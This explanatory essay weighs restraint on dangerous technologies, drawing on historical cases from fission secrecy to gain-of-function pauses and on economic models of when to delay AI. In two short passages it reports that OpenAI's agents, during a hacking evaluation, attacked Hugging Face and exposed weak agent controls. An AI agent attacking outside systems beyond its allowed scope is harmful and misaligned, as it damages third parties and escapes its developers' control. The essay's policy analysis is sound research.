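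Neither assumption alone justifies doing nothing. That would require a further claim, such as that safeguards would not work or can wait, which does not follow from how likely the technology is to arrive.

People sometimes oppose restrictions on a technology because they think it will come anyway, while also opposing spending on safeguards because it may never come. These arguments are inconsistent, since anyone confident enough in the technology's arrival to give up on prevention should also prepare for it.

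## What happened when societies restrained or regulated technologies early?

The researchers Katja Grace and Matthijs Maas have collected cases in which people seem to have chosen not to pursue a valuable technology. Many such cases would be evidence that technological progress depends partly on what people want. In each case, whether the restraint delayed the technology is a separate question from whether the fear behind it was justified, since people can hold back a harmless technology for decades or fail to hold back a deadly one.

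### Two collections of cases

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) listed nine kinds of technology that she guessed were very valuable, but that people seemed to be developing or adopting far more slowly than they could, because of worries about safety or ethics. They include nuclear power, fracking, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) and human cloning. Such restraint can do great harm. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacteria killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

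AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* used a stricter definition in 2023, counting a case only if somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall mainly on others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates for the three cases the group has investigated, including challenge trials, which test a vaccine by deliberately infecting volunteers.

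| Technology | Restraint began | Estimated value given up |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | 1974 | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | 1964 to 2011, depending on the country | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Vaccine challenge trials | 1974 | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1,000,000 lives during COVID-19 |

These sums are what society gave up, which may be far more than any one company or government could have gained. In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. A vaccine maker, for example, might not have earned much more by finishing two months earlier. He thinks social norms explain much of the restraint, especially when regulations reinforce them. Regulators also have reason to be cautious, because people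 blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful.

But norms can change quickly. Climate scientists largely avoided research on geoengineering until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers on the topic had grown more than twentyfold.

Maas, a legal scholar, looked at a wider range of cases in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). He defines restraint as a decision to hold back indefinitely from developing a technology, or at least from using it, but he also includes long unintended delays. His preliminary list has about 160 candidates, many of which need further investigation. He concludes that the record is imperfect but better than one would expect if everyone had pursued only their own interests.

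Many technologies stalled for reasons other than caution. Weavers worked for five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, and the English neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. These cases show that useful inventions can arrive very late, but they are weak evidence that people can restrain a technology on purpose. The nuclear cases are more relevant. States undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them, but nine countries have the weapons. Restraint can therefore succeed in most countries and still fail to prevent a technology from being developed.

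### Fission research, 1939–40

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, when nobody knew of an element that could sustain one. If one neutron striking an atom releases two more, and those strike other atoms, the reaction can grow until it explodes. As Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard proposed in 1935 that physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with one another. He predicted that many people would think it was too early to act until it was too late. Leading British physicists thought his reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the versions he had in mind at the time.

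The danger became more concrete in December 1938, when chemists in Germany split uranium. Szilard urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret. Both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming there would be one and taking precautions.

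By March 1939, the Columbia physicists had found that each split uranium atom releases about two neutrons, which made a chain reaction barely possible. Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay publication, and physicists in Britain and Washington offered to cooperate. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. They doubted that everyone would respect a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting, and they feared losing credit and funding to rivals who published first. An inaccurate news report had also led them to think that an American team had already announced the crucial finding.

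The attempt at secrecy lasted a few weeks, until Joliot's team published its count of the neutrons on 22 April. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, writes that German officials held a secret meeting on fission a week later, and that a secret military project followed immediately.

Secrecy worked better in 1940, after the war had started. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them, and Fermi and a colleague found that carbon would work. This time Fermi kept the result secret, at the request of a senior physicist at Columbia. German scientists got the same measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. That summer, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks, he and his colleagues were withholding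 sensitive results without government help.

Weart thinks that publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. In a study summarised in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Grace concluded more cautiously that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but may have made little difference because it was far behind for unrelated reasons. The secrecy also hurt the Allies, since French scientists who had fled to Britain neglected carbon too, and the British followed their lead. It also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin to urge him to build a bomb.

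Szilard was right that a bomb was possible, but many of his colleagues were wrong about Germany. It decided against a full-scale bomb project in 1942, according to *Are you really in a race?*, so the United States was racing almost alone for the rest of the war. Few other countries could have paid for a bomb during the war, even if they had known how to build one. Ord reports that the United States spent $1.8 billion in the last three years of its project, more than a hundred times what it had spent in the previous three.

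### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar, 1974–76

When biologists began moving genes between species in the early 1970s, some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments, and as far as anyone knows, everybody complied.

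About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the moratorium with safety rules. Experiments that seemed riskier required stricter laboratory precautions, and scientists agreed not to do the most dangerous ones. For some work they had to use weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these rules into official guidelines in 1976 and began relaxing them within a few years as evidence of safety accumulated.

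The moratorium delayed some experiments by seven months, and others had to wait until the guidelines appeared. These delays did little harm. By 1978 scientists had made human insulin in bacteria, and American regulators approved it as a drug in 1982.

The fear turned out to be exaggerated. In half a century, nobody has traced an outbreak to this kind of experiment, even though scientants now do it routinely under much looser rules. Nobody knew this in 1974, and a short pause was a way to find out without losing much. Asilomar is also an easy case because the scientists only had to wait, and most of them wanted to resume the work. The organisers had left biological weapons off the agenda.

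### The Biological Weapons Convention, 1972

Several countries had already developed biological weapons by 1969, when President Nixon ended the American programme. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling them, opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. More than 180 countries have joined, but the convention has no inspectors.

The Soviet Union helped sponsor the treaty and secretly expanded its own programme at about the same time. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on it, many at Biopreparat, an organisation that pretended to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia's president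 admitted its existence in 1992. Ken Alibek, a Biopreparat leader who also defected, said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

The treaty therefore failed to stop the largest programme for most of its first two decades. It probably had more effect elsewhere, and Maas includes biological weapons among the technologies that states slowed or limited. But the countries that complied gave up little, because germs are hard to aim and slow to act, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Their compliance is therefore weak evidence that a country would give up a weapon it thought could decide a war. The fear behind the treaty was justified, since the Soviet programme turned smallpox and other diseases into weapons and had at least one deadly accident.

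### Human cloning and heritable genome editing

In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. She was the only lamb from 277 attempts. Many countries soon banned the cloning of babies, and in 2005 the UN General Assembly called for a worldwide prohibition in a nonbinding declaration. The United States refused to fund such work but never passed a federal ban.

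Nobody has produced a verified human clone since. Technical difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because scientists cloned human embryos to obtain stem cells in 2013, and a Chinese team announced two cloned monkeys in 2018. Grace sees this kind of research as a striking example of restraint because countries avoid it without any explicit agreement, even though she thinks it could make them more competitive. However, few people want a clone of themselves, and infertile couples usually have better options, so the temptation may be small. Scientists also had good reason to fear for the children's health, because many cloned animals had died before or soon after birth.

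Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in ways its descendants can inherit. It became much easier after 2012, when scientists showed how to cut DNA precisely with a tool called CRISPR. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit said that using heritable editing to make babies would be irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Less than three years later, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, and a third child with edited DNA was born afterwards.

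He Jiankui edited human embryos to try to protect the resulting children from HIV by disabling a gene that the virus uses to enter cells. His edits did not reproduce the natural mutation he was trying to copy, and doctors already had safer ways to prevent the father's infection from reaching the children. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019. The case justified the fear that somebody would use the technology too early, but wider fears about parents designing their children remain untested. Restraint delayed the use of edited embryos in pregnancies by almost everyone, but it could not stop one determined scientist with access to an ordinary fertility clinic.

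### The pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function experiments give an organism new abilities. The controversial ones make a pathogen deadlier or help it spread, so that scientists can learn which natural strains to watch. In 2011 two teams revealed that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012 flu researchers around the world agreed to stop such work for sixty days, but the pause lasted a year.

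In October 2014, after its laboratories mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox, the US government stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It exempted some projects after scientists argued that public health depended on them. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for risky proposals. Both bird flu teams got permission under this review to resume similar work.

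The day before a broader policy was due to take effect in May 2025, President Trump signed an order that again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The order called for a replacement policy within 120 days, but the government missed that deadline. More than ten years after the first pause, officials and scientists were still arguing about which experiments the rules should cover.

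The 2014 pause on gain-of-function experiments lasted three years and delayed a small number of projects. It did not apply to scientists in other countries or those with private funding. It is still unclear whether the fear that such experiments could start a pandemic was justified. Scientists disagree about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, and a laboratory accident would not by itself show that anyone had made the virus more dangerous. The influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 was almost identical to one from the 1950s, so many virologists think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. That suggests research can start a pandemic, but not that gain-of-function experiments have done so.

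### How AI differs from these technologies

In several of Maas's cases, people held back from developing technologies that would take a long time to build, had an uncertain payoff and would earn nothing along the way. Sometimes a single institution controlled the technology, or the public disliked it. Mirror bacteria have several of these features, but AI has fewer because it has many developers and paying customers.

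AI's commercial value also creates powerful opponents of restraint. A commenter on *Efficacy of AI activism* objects that earlier restrictions did not face corporations willing to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying. Nuclear power is a partial counterexample. It was already an industry when American safety rules made plants, by Korzekwa's estimate, ten times as expensive to build. The rules also slowed the technology's development, because companies built fewer reactors and so had less chance to learn how to make them cheaper. Restricting the release of AI models may slow development less, since a company can keep improving a model that it hasn't released.

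The timing of regulation may also matter. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that regulators can prevent an innovation much more easily than they can stop its spread, because anyone who copies a technology already knows that it works. This favours acting before a dangerous capability exists, though it is too late to do so for existing AI abilities.

States also expect AI to give them a military advantage, which nobody expects of human cloning. The closest precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed international control of atomic energy and the Soviet Union refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) concludes from the literature that rivals are unlikely to see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead, and that a disruptive technology can briefly make radical proposals politically possible, even if most of them fail.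 In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith is more hopeful about restraint within a country than between countries, because national governments can already enforce laws on companies and nobody has equivalent power over governments. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity.

The most advanced AI is in one way easier to detect than a secret weapons laboratory, because developers need huge numbers of specialised chips, which come from a narrow supply chain. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a plan in which governments would track chip production and require every large group of AI chips to be in a monitored data centre. Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing, and Korzekwa points out that a data centre training an AI may be hard to distinguish from one updating a search engine.

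Detection may also get harder each year. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the computation needed to train an AI to a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. If that continued for five years, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 400 of the same chips (100,000 ÷ 3⁵).

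A pause might also achieve little if AI caught up quickly afterwards using the better chips companies had built in the meantime. Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a pause followed by a rapid return to the old trend, and concluded that there were none. This suggests that delays often last, although AI could be an exception if chips kept improving during a pause.

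### What success rate does the record support?

| Restraint | How long it held | Did it delay the technology? | Was the fear justified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission secrecy | Weeks in 1939; through the war from 1940 | Probably slowed Germany a little | Yes about the bomb, largely no about a German one |
| Recombinant DNA moratorium | Seven months, then rules | Yes, briefly | Apparently not |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Since 1975, with major cheating | Yes in many countries, not in the Soviet Union | Yes |
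| Cloning and heritable editing | Cloning since 1997; editing until 2018, then mostly | Yes, with one known violator | Yes about premature editing, otherwise untested |
| Gain-of-function funding pause | Three years | Yes, for a few projects | Unresolved |

Restraint delayed something in all five cases, but only the recombinant DNA moratorium clearly had everyone's compliance for as long as it was supposed to last. The success rate is therefore five out of five or one out of five, depending on which of these counts as success. Five cases are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. Even if they were a random sample, five successes would be compatible with a true rate as low as 48%, and one success with a true rate as high as 72%.

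People remember some historical cases much better than others, so the known cases are not a random sample. Maas argues that this makes restraint look rarer than it is. Weapons that were never built are much less well known than those that states built, and records of them may not survive. When people hear of an abandoned technology, they may assume it could never have worked.

There are also biases in the opposite direction, which can make restraint look more successful than it was. Grace and Maas were looking for examples of restraint, so their collections contain few failures. Some of the abandoned technologies may have been useless, in which case abandoning them took little restraint. Successful cheating also leaves few records. If no Soviet scientist had defected, the Biological Weapons Convention might look much more successful.

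Nobody can calculate a success rate for restraint, because nobody knows how many serious attempts people have made, including the forgotten ones. If all 160 of Maas's candidates were real successes, the rate would be 80% if there had been 200 attempts and 8% if there had been 2,000. The record does show that restraint sometimes works, and it suggests that restraint works best when people have little to gain from a technology and cannot easily develop it in secret.

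Even if restraint usually succeeds, that might not be enough for the most dangerous technologies. As Korzekwa notes, two nuclear power plants are about twice as worrying as one to somebody concerned about nuclear waste, but a single powerful AI might endanger the whole world. If twenty groups could each build such a system, and each had an independent 95% chance of deciding not to, the chance that all twenty would hold back would be about 36%.

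## Does uncertainty favour waiting or acting early?

In most of the historical cases, people had to decide whether to hold back before they knew whether their fear was justified. Some think this uncertainty is a reason to wait for better evidence, while others think it is a reason to be careful early.

Part of the disagreement arises because "waiting" can mean delaying a technology or delaying the precautions against it. The same economic argument can support either, depending on whether the technology or the precautions would be harder to undo.

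### Option value

The argument goes back to two papers from 1974. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* considers whether to develop land that nobody could later restore. Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* uses the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

Suppose that developing some land brings 2 this year and 10 next year. Preserving it brings nothing this year, and next year people will discover that the preserved land is worth either 0 or 18, with equal chances. The average is 9, so a planner who looks only at averages will develop the land at once and get 12. A planner who preserves the land for a year can choose after learning what it is worth. Half the time she will develop it and get 10, and half the time she will keep it and get 18, for an average of 14, so she should wait.

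If she expected to learn nothing, preserving the land for a year would be worth only 10, because next year she would choose development on the basis of the averages. The difference between 14 and 10 is the option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes it as follows, where E means the average over everything that might happen:

Option value = E[max(value if developed, value if preserved)] − max(E[value if developed], E[value if preserved])

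This can never be negative, since a planner can always ignore what she learns and choose as she would have done before. It also doesn't depend on disliking risk. Henry proved that even planners who are indifferent to risk make irreversible decisions too often if they replace uncertain quantities with their averages.

Waiting has option value only if people will learn something useful and will still be able to act on it. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, points out that delay can mean missing an important opportunity, and that waiting is better than acting now only if people expect to be better informed later or expect the action itself to improve.

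Economists have since found exceptions to the original result. When people can choose how much to develop, instead of having to develop everything or nothing, the prospect of learning can sometimes justify developing more now. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the result still holds widely and that the true exceptions are probably unimportant in practice. Fisher was defending his own theory, but the dispute is about unusual cases rather than the basic logic.

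### Irreversibility on both sides

Option value is often an argument for holding back a dangerous technology. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot take back the copies people have downloaded, and nobody could remove mirror bacteria from the world's soil. Delaying such a step has option value if we would learn in the meantime whether it is safe.

Precautions can be irreversible too. The OECD notes in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that policy costs can be as hard to recover as environmental losses, for example when a company buys equipment that has only one use. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* applies the same reasoning to regulation. Governments rarely repeal rules, so an official who waits before making one can still decide whether to make it.

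History supports both waiting and acting early. The American ban on strep A vaccine trials lasted for decades, while the rules on recombinant DNA began to loosen within a few years. A precaution that expires unless officials renew it is easier to undo than a permanent ban, so there is less reason to delay it.

The two kinds of irreversibility can also differ enormously in size. People can replace money spent on an unnecessary safeguard, but nobody recovers from extinction. This doesn't always justify precaution, because wasting the money is often much more likely than extinction.

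### A worked example

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a technology will cause a harm of 1,000. A safeguard costs 20 and, if people adopt it now, prevents half the harm. The expected loss from acting now is the cost plus 10% of the remaining harm:

20 + 0.1 × 500 = 70

If people wait, they will learn whether the danger is real and pay the 20 only if it is. A late safeguard may prevent less of the harm, however. If it prevents 20%, the expected loss is:

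0.1 × (20 + 800) = 82

| Share of the harm prevented by late action | Expected loss from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82 | Act now |
| 32% | 70 | Equally good |
| 45% | 57 | Wait |

Never acting has an expected loss of 100, so people who refuse to act now should at least be ready to act later.

Waiting saves 18 on average, because there is a 90% chance that people won't have to pay the 20. But in the 10% of cases where the danger is real, acting late gives less protection. If late action prevents 32% of the harm instead of 50%, the average loss is 0.1 × 180 = 18, which cancels the saving.

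How effective late action must be to justify waiting depends heavily on the size of the harm. If the harm were 10,000, late action would have to prevent about 48% of it for waiting to be as good as acting now. Waiting could still save 18 on the safeguard, but each percentage point of lost protection would allow ten times as much harm.

The example assumes that people will always recognise a real danger in time, which favours waiting. If they recognise it only half the time and otherwise do nothing, the expected loss from waiting rises from 57 to 78.5, even with late action that prevents 45% of the harm, so acting now is better. Acting now would still be better if the late safeguard worked as well as the early one. If late action prevents 45% of the harm, people need about a 70% chance of recognising the danger for waiting to break even. The biosecurity panel expected a dangerous AI capability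 to arrive after 2030, but a model was already about to reach it, which suggests that such recognition is far from guaranteed.

The example may also be unfair to early action because it treats the 20 as lost forever. If people could recover 15 of it after learning that the danger was not real, the expected loss from acting now would fall to 56.5, slightly less than the 57 from waiting in the most favourable row of the table. People who want to act early can therefore strengthen their case by choosing precautions that are easy to undo.

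### Collingridge's dilemma

Information usually improves with time, while the chance to act on it shrinks. Collingridge called this the dilemma of control in *The social control of technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology early in its development, but they cannot yet foresee its social effects. By the time they can see those effects, "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming" (Collingridge, quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012).

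The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that groups that benefit from a technology come to resist controls on it, an idea similar to Hughes's technological momentum. A government that wants to restrict AI in 2026 faces a large industry and millions of users that it would not have faced in 2016.

The best time to act may therefore be somewhere between the earliest and latest moments. In the worked example, acting now has an expected loss of 70, and waiting for certainty has an expected loss of 82 if late action still prevents 20% of the harm. Suppose that at some point in between, people have a 90% chance of recognising a real danger, and acting then still prevents 40% of the harm. If there are no false alarms, waiting until that point has an expected loss of about 66, which is lower than either alternative. However, nobody can be sure when that point is.

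Collingridge's solution was to keep technologies easy to correct, so that mistakes could be fixed, rather than to get better at prediction. One way to do this is to keep alternatives available. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, suggests that governments fund AI designs that companies are neglecting, so that regulators have something to switch to if the dominant design turns out to be harmful. He notes that nuclear power lacked this kind of safeguard, as early design choices followed military needs rather than what would have been safest or most efficient.

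The dilemma is only a tendency, and it is weaker when scientists can predict a harm from theory. Szilard and the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria could say something useful without waiting for the technology to exist. This is more difficult with AI because a model's abilities are often hard to predict before developers train it.

### The precautionary principle

Many governments and campaigners respond to uncertainty by invoking the precautionary principle. In its mild form, from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. In its strong form, nobody may go ahead with a potentially dangerous activity until its promoters have shown it is safe.

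A 2023 open letter on AI came close to the strong form. It asked laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and use the time to write safety rules that would make advanced systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". An article in Business & Finance describes the signatories as following the precautionary principle and notes that no visible pause followed.

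The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in the early 2000s that the strong form of the precautionary principle is incoherent, because it forbids both action and inaction. It would forbid using a new vaccine that might injure people, but also forbid withholding it, because people might then die of the disease. He thinks people don't notice the contradiction because they look at only some of the risks, often the new or vivid ones. The same problem arises with AI, since releasing a powerful system might cause a disaster, but blocking it might delay a cure for a deadly disease.

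Sunstein's objection doesn't affect the mild form, which only rules out uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. But it gives little guidance, since people can accept it and still disagree about whether a measure is worth taking. Several writers have therefore tried to improve the principle by limiting when it applies.

Sunstein himself defended narrower versions of the precautionary principle for catastrophic and irreversible harms. He thought governments should pay particular attention to the worst outcomes when they cannot assign probabilities, and should be willing to pay something to keep their options open, which is option value again. He still wanted them to count the costs and dangers of the precautions.

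In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed that people should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, but only if they have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what this option guarantees, and face unacceptable possible outcomes under the other options. The threatened outcomes must also be realistic, because otherwise any imaginable disaster would be enough to justify caution.

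Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, emphasised proportionality in a 2015 book. He argued that people must judge a precaution's harms by the same standard of evidence they use to justify it, and should not take the precaution if its harms would rule it out by that standard. Among the precautions that pass, they should prefer the less burdensome ones.

A ban on creating mirror bacteria does well under all these versions, because the possible harm is enormous and the ban would give up very little. A ban on advanced AI is harder to justify under Gardiner's version, since many people care a lot about the benefits it might bring. The constant surveillance that Bostrom discussed as a defence against dangerous inventions probably fails Steel's test, because anyone who would accept it out of worry about speculative disasters should also worry that it would lead to permanent tyranny.

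The repaired versions avoid Sunstein's contradiction, but people still have to judge which outcomes are realistic and which losses are unacceptable. In the case of AI, people disagree mostly about those judgements.

### Learning by waiting

The discussion so far has not covered how people will learn whether a technology is dangerous. Arrow and Fisher assumed that information would arrive with time, whatever anybody decided to do with the land. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, called this "independent learning". The assumption is reasonable for a forest whose value will become clearer anyway, but less obviously so for a new technology. Three economic models lead to different conclusions about AI largely because their assumptions about how people learn differ.

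Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume independent learning. In their model, every sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a hidden flaw that eventually causes a disaster. When that happens, some of the sectors using it cannot switch back and suffer lasting damage. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the flaw exists. A sector should adopt the new technology once the following holds:

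gain from using it now > chance of disaster now × chance of being unable to switch back × lasting loss if stuck

As people grow more confident and the technology improves, the left side rises relative to the right. Sectors where a disaster would do little damage should therefore adopt it first, and the most dangerous ones last. Adoption should usually start slowly and speed up later.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% initial chance that the flaw exists. If it exists, the disaster takes twenty years on average to arrive, half the sectors using the technology cannot switch back, and the yearly damage is one to five times what a sector produces. The chance that the flaw exists falls to about 8% after twenty years without a disaster, and to about 3% after forty. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, full adoption should take about forty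 years.

If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take longer still, almost sixty years. This is partly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. At their discount rate of 4%, a yearly damage that starts at 1 has a total present value of about 71 if it grows by 2.6% a year, and 500 if it grows by 3.8%. Faster improvement also makes the long-run benefits so large that losing a few early years matters less. When the damage from a disaster is small compared with a sector's output, faster improvement instead favours faster adoption.

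In this model, companies left to themselves adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or barring it from the most dangerous sectors until there is more evidence that it is safe.

The model's weakest assumption is that people learn just as fast when nobody uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman say they assumed this for simplicity and that many misuses can become apparent without widespread adoption. The model also assumes that the new technology improves at the same rate whether or not anybody uses it. But AI companies pay for much of their research with money from customers and investors, so slow adoption would probably slow AI's progress. The figures of forty and sixty years are illustrations rather than advice about AI, since small changes in growth or discount rates can alter them greatly.

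### Learning by using

Gans instead assumes that people learn a technology is harmful only by using it, and that wider use makes them more likely to find out. His model has two periods. If the technology is harmful and everyone uses it in the first period, they are certain to learn this before the second.

Suppose universal use of a technology brings a benefit of 10 per period, and there is a 35% chance that the technology is harmful and also does damage of 30 per period. The average result of using it is 10 − 0.35 × 30 = −0.5 per period, so people who had no way to learn whether it was harmful would never use it. The table shows the total expected value over both periods, without discounting, if people learn by using it and then make the best choice they can.

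| Use in the first period | If people can stop using it later | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Half of full use | 2.75 | 1 |
| Full use | 6 | −1 |

When use is reversible, people should adopt the technology fully even though they expect to lose 0.5 in the first period, because there is a 65% chance that they will find it harmless and gain 10 in the second, and otherwise they can stop. When use is irreversible, full adoption is a mistake because people may be stuck with a harmful technology. A limited trial is still better than never using it, since a trial that reveals no harm makes wider use worthwhile.

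If harms appear only through use, someone slightly pessimistic about AI may have a reason to speed up its early adoption. An optimist, who would otherwise have adopted it everywhere at once, should slow down if adoption is irreversible. Gans also considers learning in a laboratory, without real-world use. Laboratory learning gives people no reason to speed up adoption, and sometimes gives them a reason to delay it.

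The model fits the harms Gans mainly has in mind, such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, but it fits extinction poorly because it relies on people being able to observe a harm and then change course.

People can also learn about AI without releasing it to the public. OpenAI's hacking evaluation in July revealed weaknesses in how the company controlled its agents, but the evaluation was itself unsafe because the agents attacked Hugging Face. This makes Gans's distinction between use and laboratory research less clear for AI agents than for a drug or a bridge.

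### A speed limit that adapts

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. In its model, a company chooses how far to scale up a technology in each period and cannot scale it back down. The company learns partly by scaling up and partly by letting time pass. It knows at least as much about the danger as the regulator does but is more willing to take risks, either because the harm falls mostly on other people or because the company gets a large share of the gains.

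The regulator doesn't know exactly what the company knows or wants, so Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule that gives society the best result in the worst case. That rule is a cap on how far the company may scale up the technology in each period. The cap rises as evidence of safety accumulates and stops rising if the evidence is bad. The regulator sets it by asking how far she would scale up the technology herself, given what she knows. Below the cap, the company can do as it likes without paying a tax.

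This works because the company is more eager to scale up than society is. If it scales up to the cap, society gets what the regulator would have chosen. If it holds back, it must have learned something worrying or expect to learn something soon, and society gains from its restraint. A tax designed for a particular kind of company could do better if the regulator guessed the kind correctly, but otherwise it offers no such guarantee.

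Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that this is the only such rule the regulator would still want to enforce later, whatever the company had done in the meantime. This matters because companies are unlikely to respect a limit they expect officials to abandon. The same approach works if people can also develop safeguards over time. Waiting then lets them both learn more about the danger and reduce it.

The proof doesn't show where the limits should be. To set the cap, the regulator needs estimates of the danger and the benefits, and if those are badly wrong, the cap will be too. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open who should decide, and how anyone would monitor and enforce the decision. Their model has a single company, whereas real regulators would also have to deal with rivals in countries that set no limits. Some of the most worrying advances in AI come from better algorithms, which are harder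 to measure than the number of chips a company uses.

Writing in June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo think that the 2023 call for a pause was premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling them up had taught people a great deal. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face a month later, but that attack was far from a catastrophe. The better objection is that a good outcome doesn't prove the decision to continue was wise. If continuing in 2023 had carried a 10% risk of disaster, it would have ended well nine times out of ten. Whether the proposed six-month pause was worthwhile depends on what people could reasonably have believed at the time, how much they would have learned during it, and what they would have lost by delaying.

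## How much delay is worth its cost?

Even if delaying advanced AI makes it safer, people may die during the delay whom the technology would have saved. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that superintelligence could save many of them by curing diseases and reversing ageing. In a world of about eight billion people, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths. So even if AI would have prevented every death during a one-year delay, the delay would still save lives in expectation if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

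This comparison leaves out income, quality of life and people not yet born. Economists and philosophers have built models that count these things in different ways, and their conclusions range from launching immediately to waiting decades.

### Trading growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), imagines a society that can run a powerful AI for as long as it likes. While the AI is running, incomes grow by 10% a year, and there is a 1% chance each year that it kills everyone. When people switch it off, the growth and the danger both end. They should switch it off when:

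value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk

The right side is 10% ÷ 1%, or 10. Jones assumes that a year of life is initially worth six times what a person consumes in it. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the left side rises. How quickly it reaches 10 depends on γ (gamma), which measures how fast the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much.

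| γ | Years to run the AI | Final income compared with today's | Chance of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

When γ is 2, even unlimited wealth would raise well-being by only a sixth, so it would justify at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction. Economists disagree about γ, so the model can't be used to determine how much risk to accept until they settle on a value. The acceptable risk is much higher if AI makes people live longer, because they would then be risking years of life to gain more years of life.

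In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones considers paying for safety instead of giving up growth. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, which implies that a person should pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of dying. That is more than a year of American economic output per person, or more than a tenth of output each year if spread over ten years.

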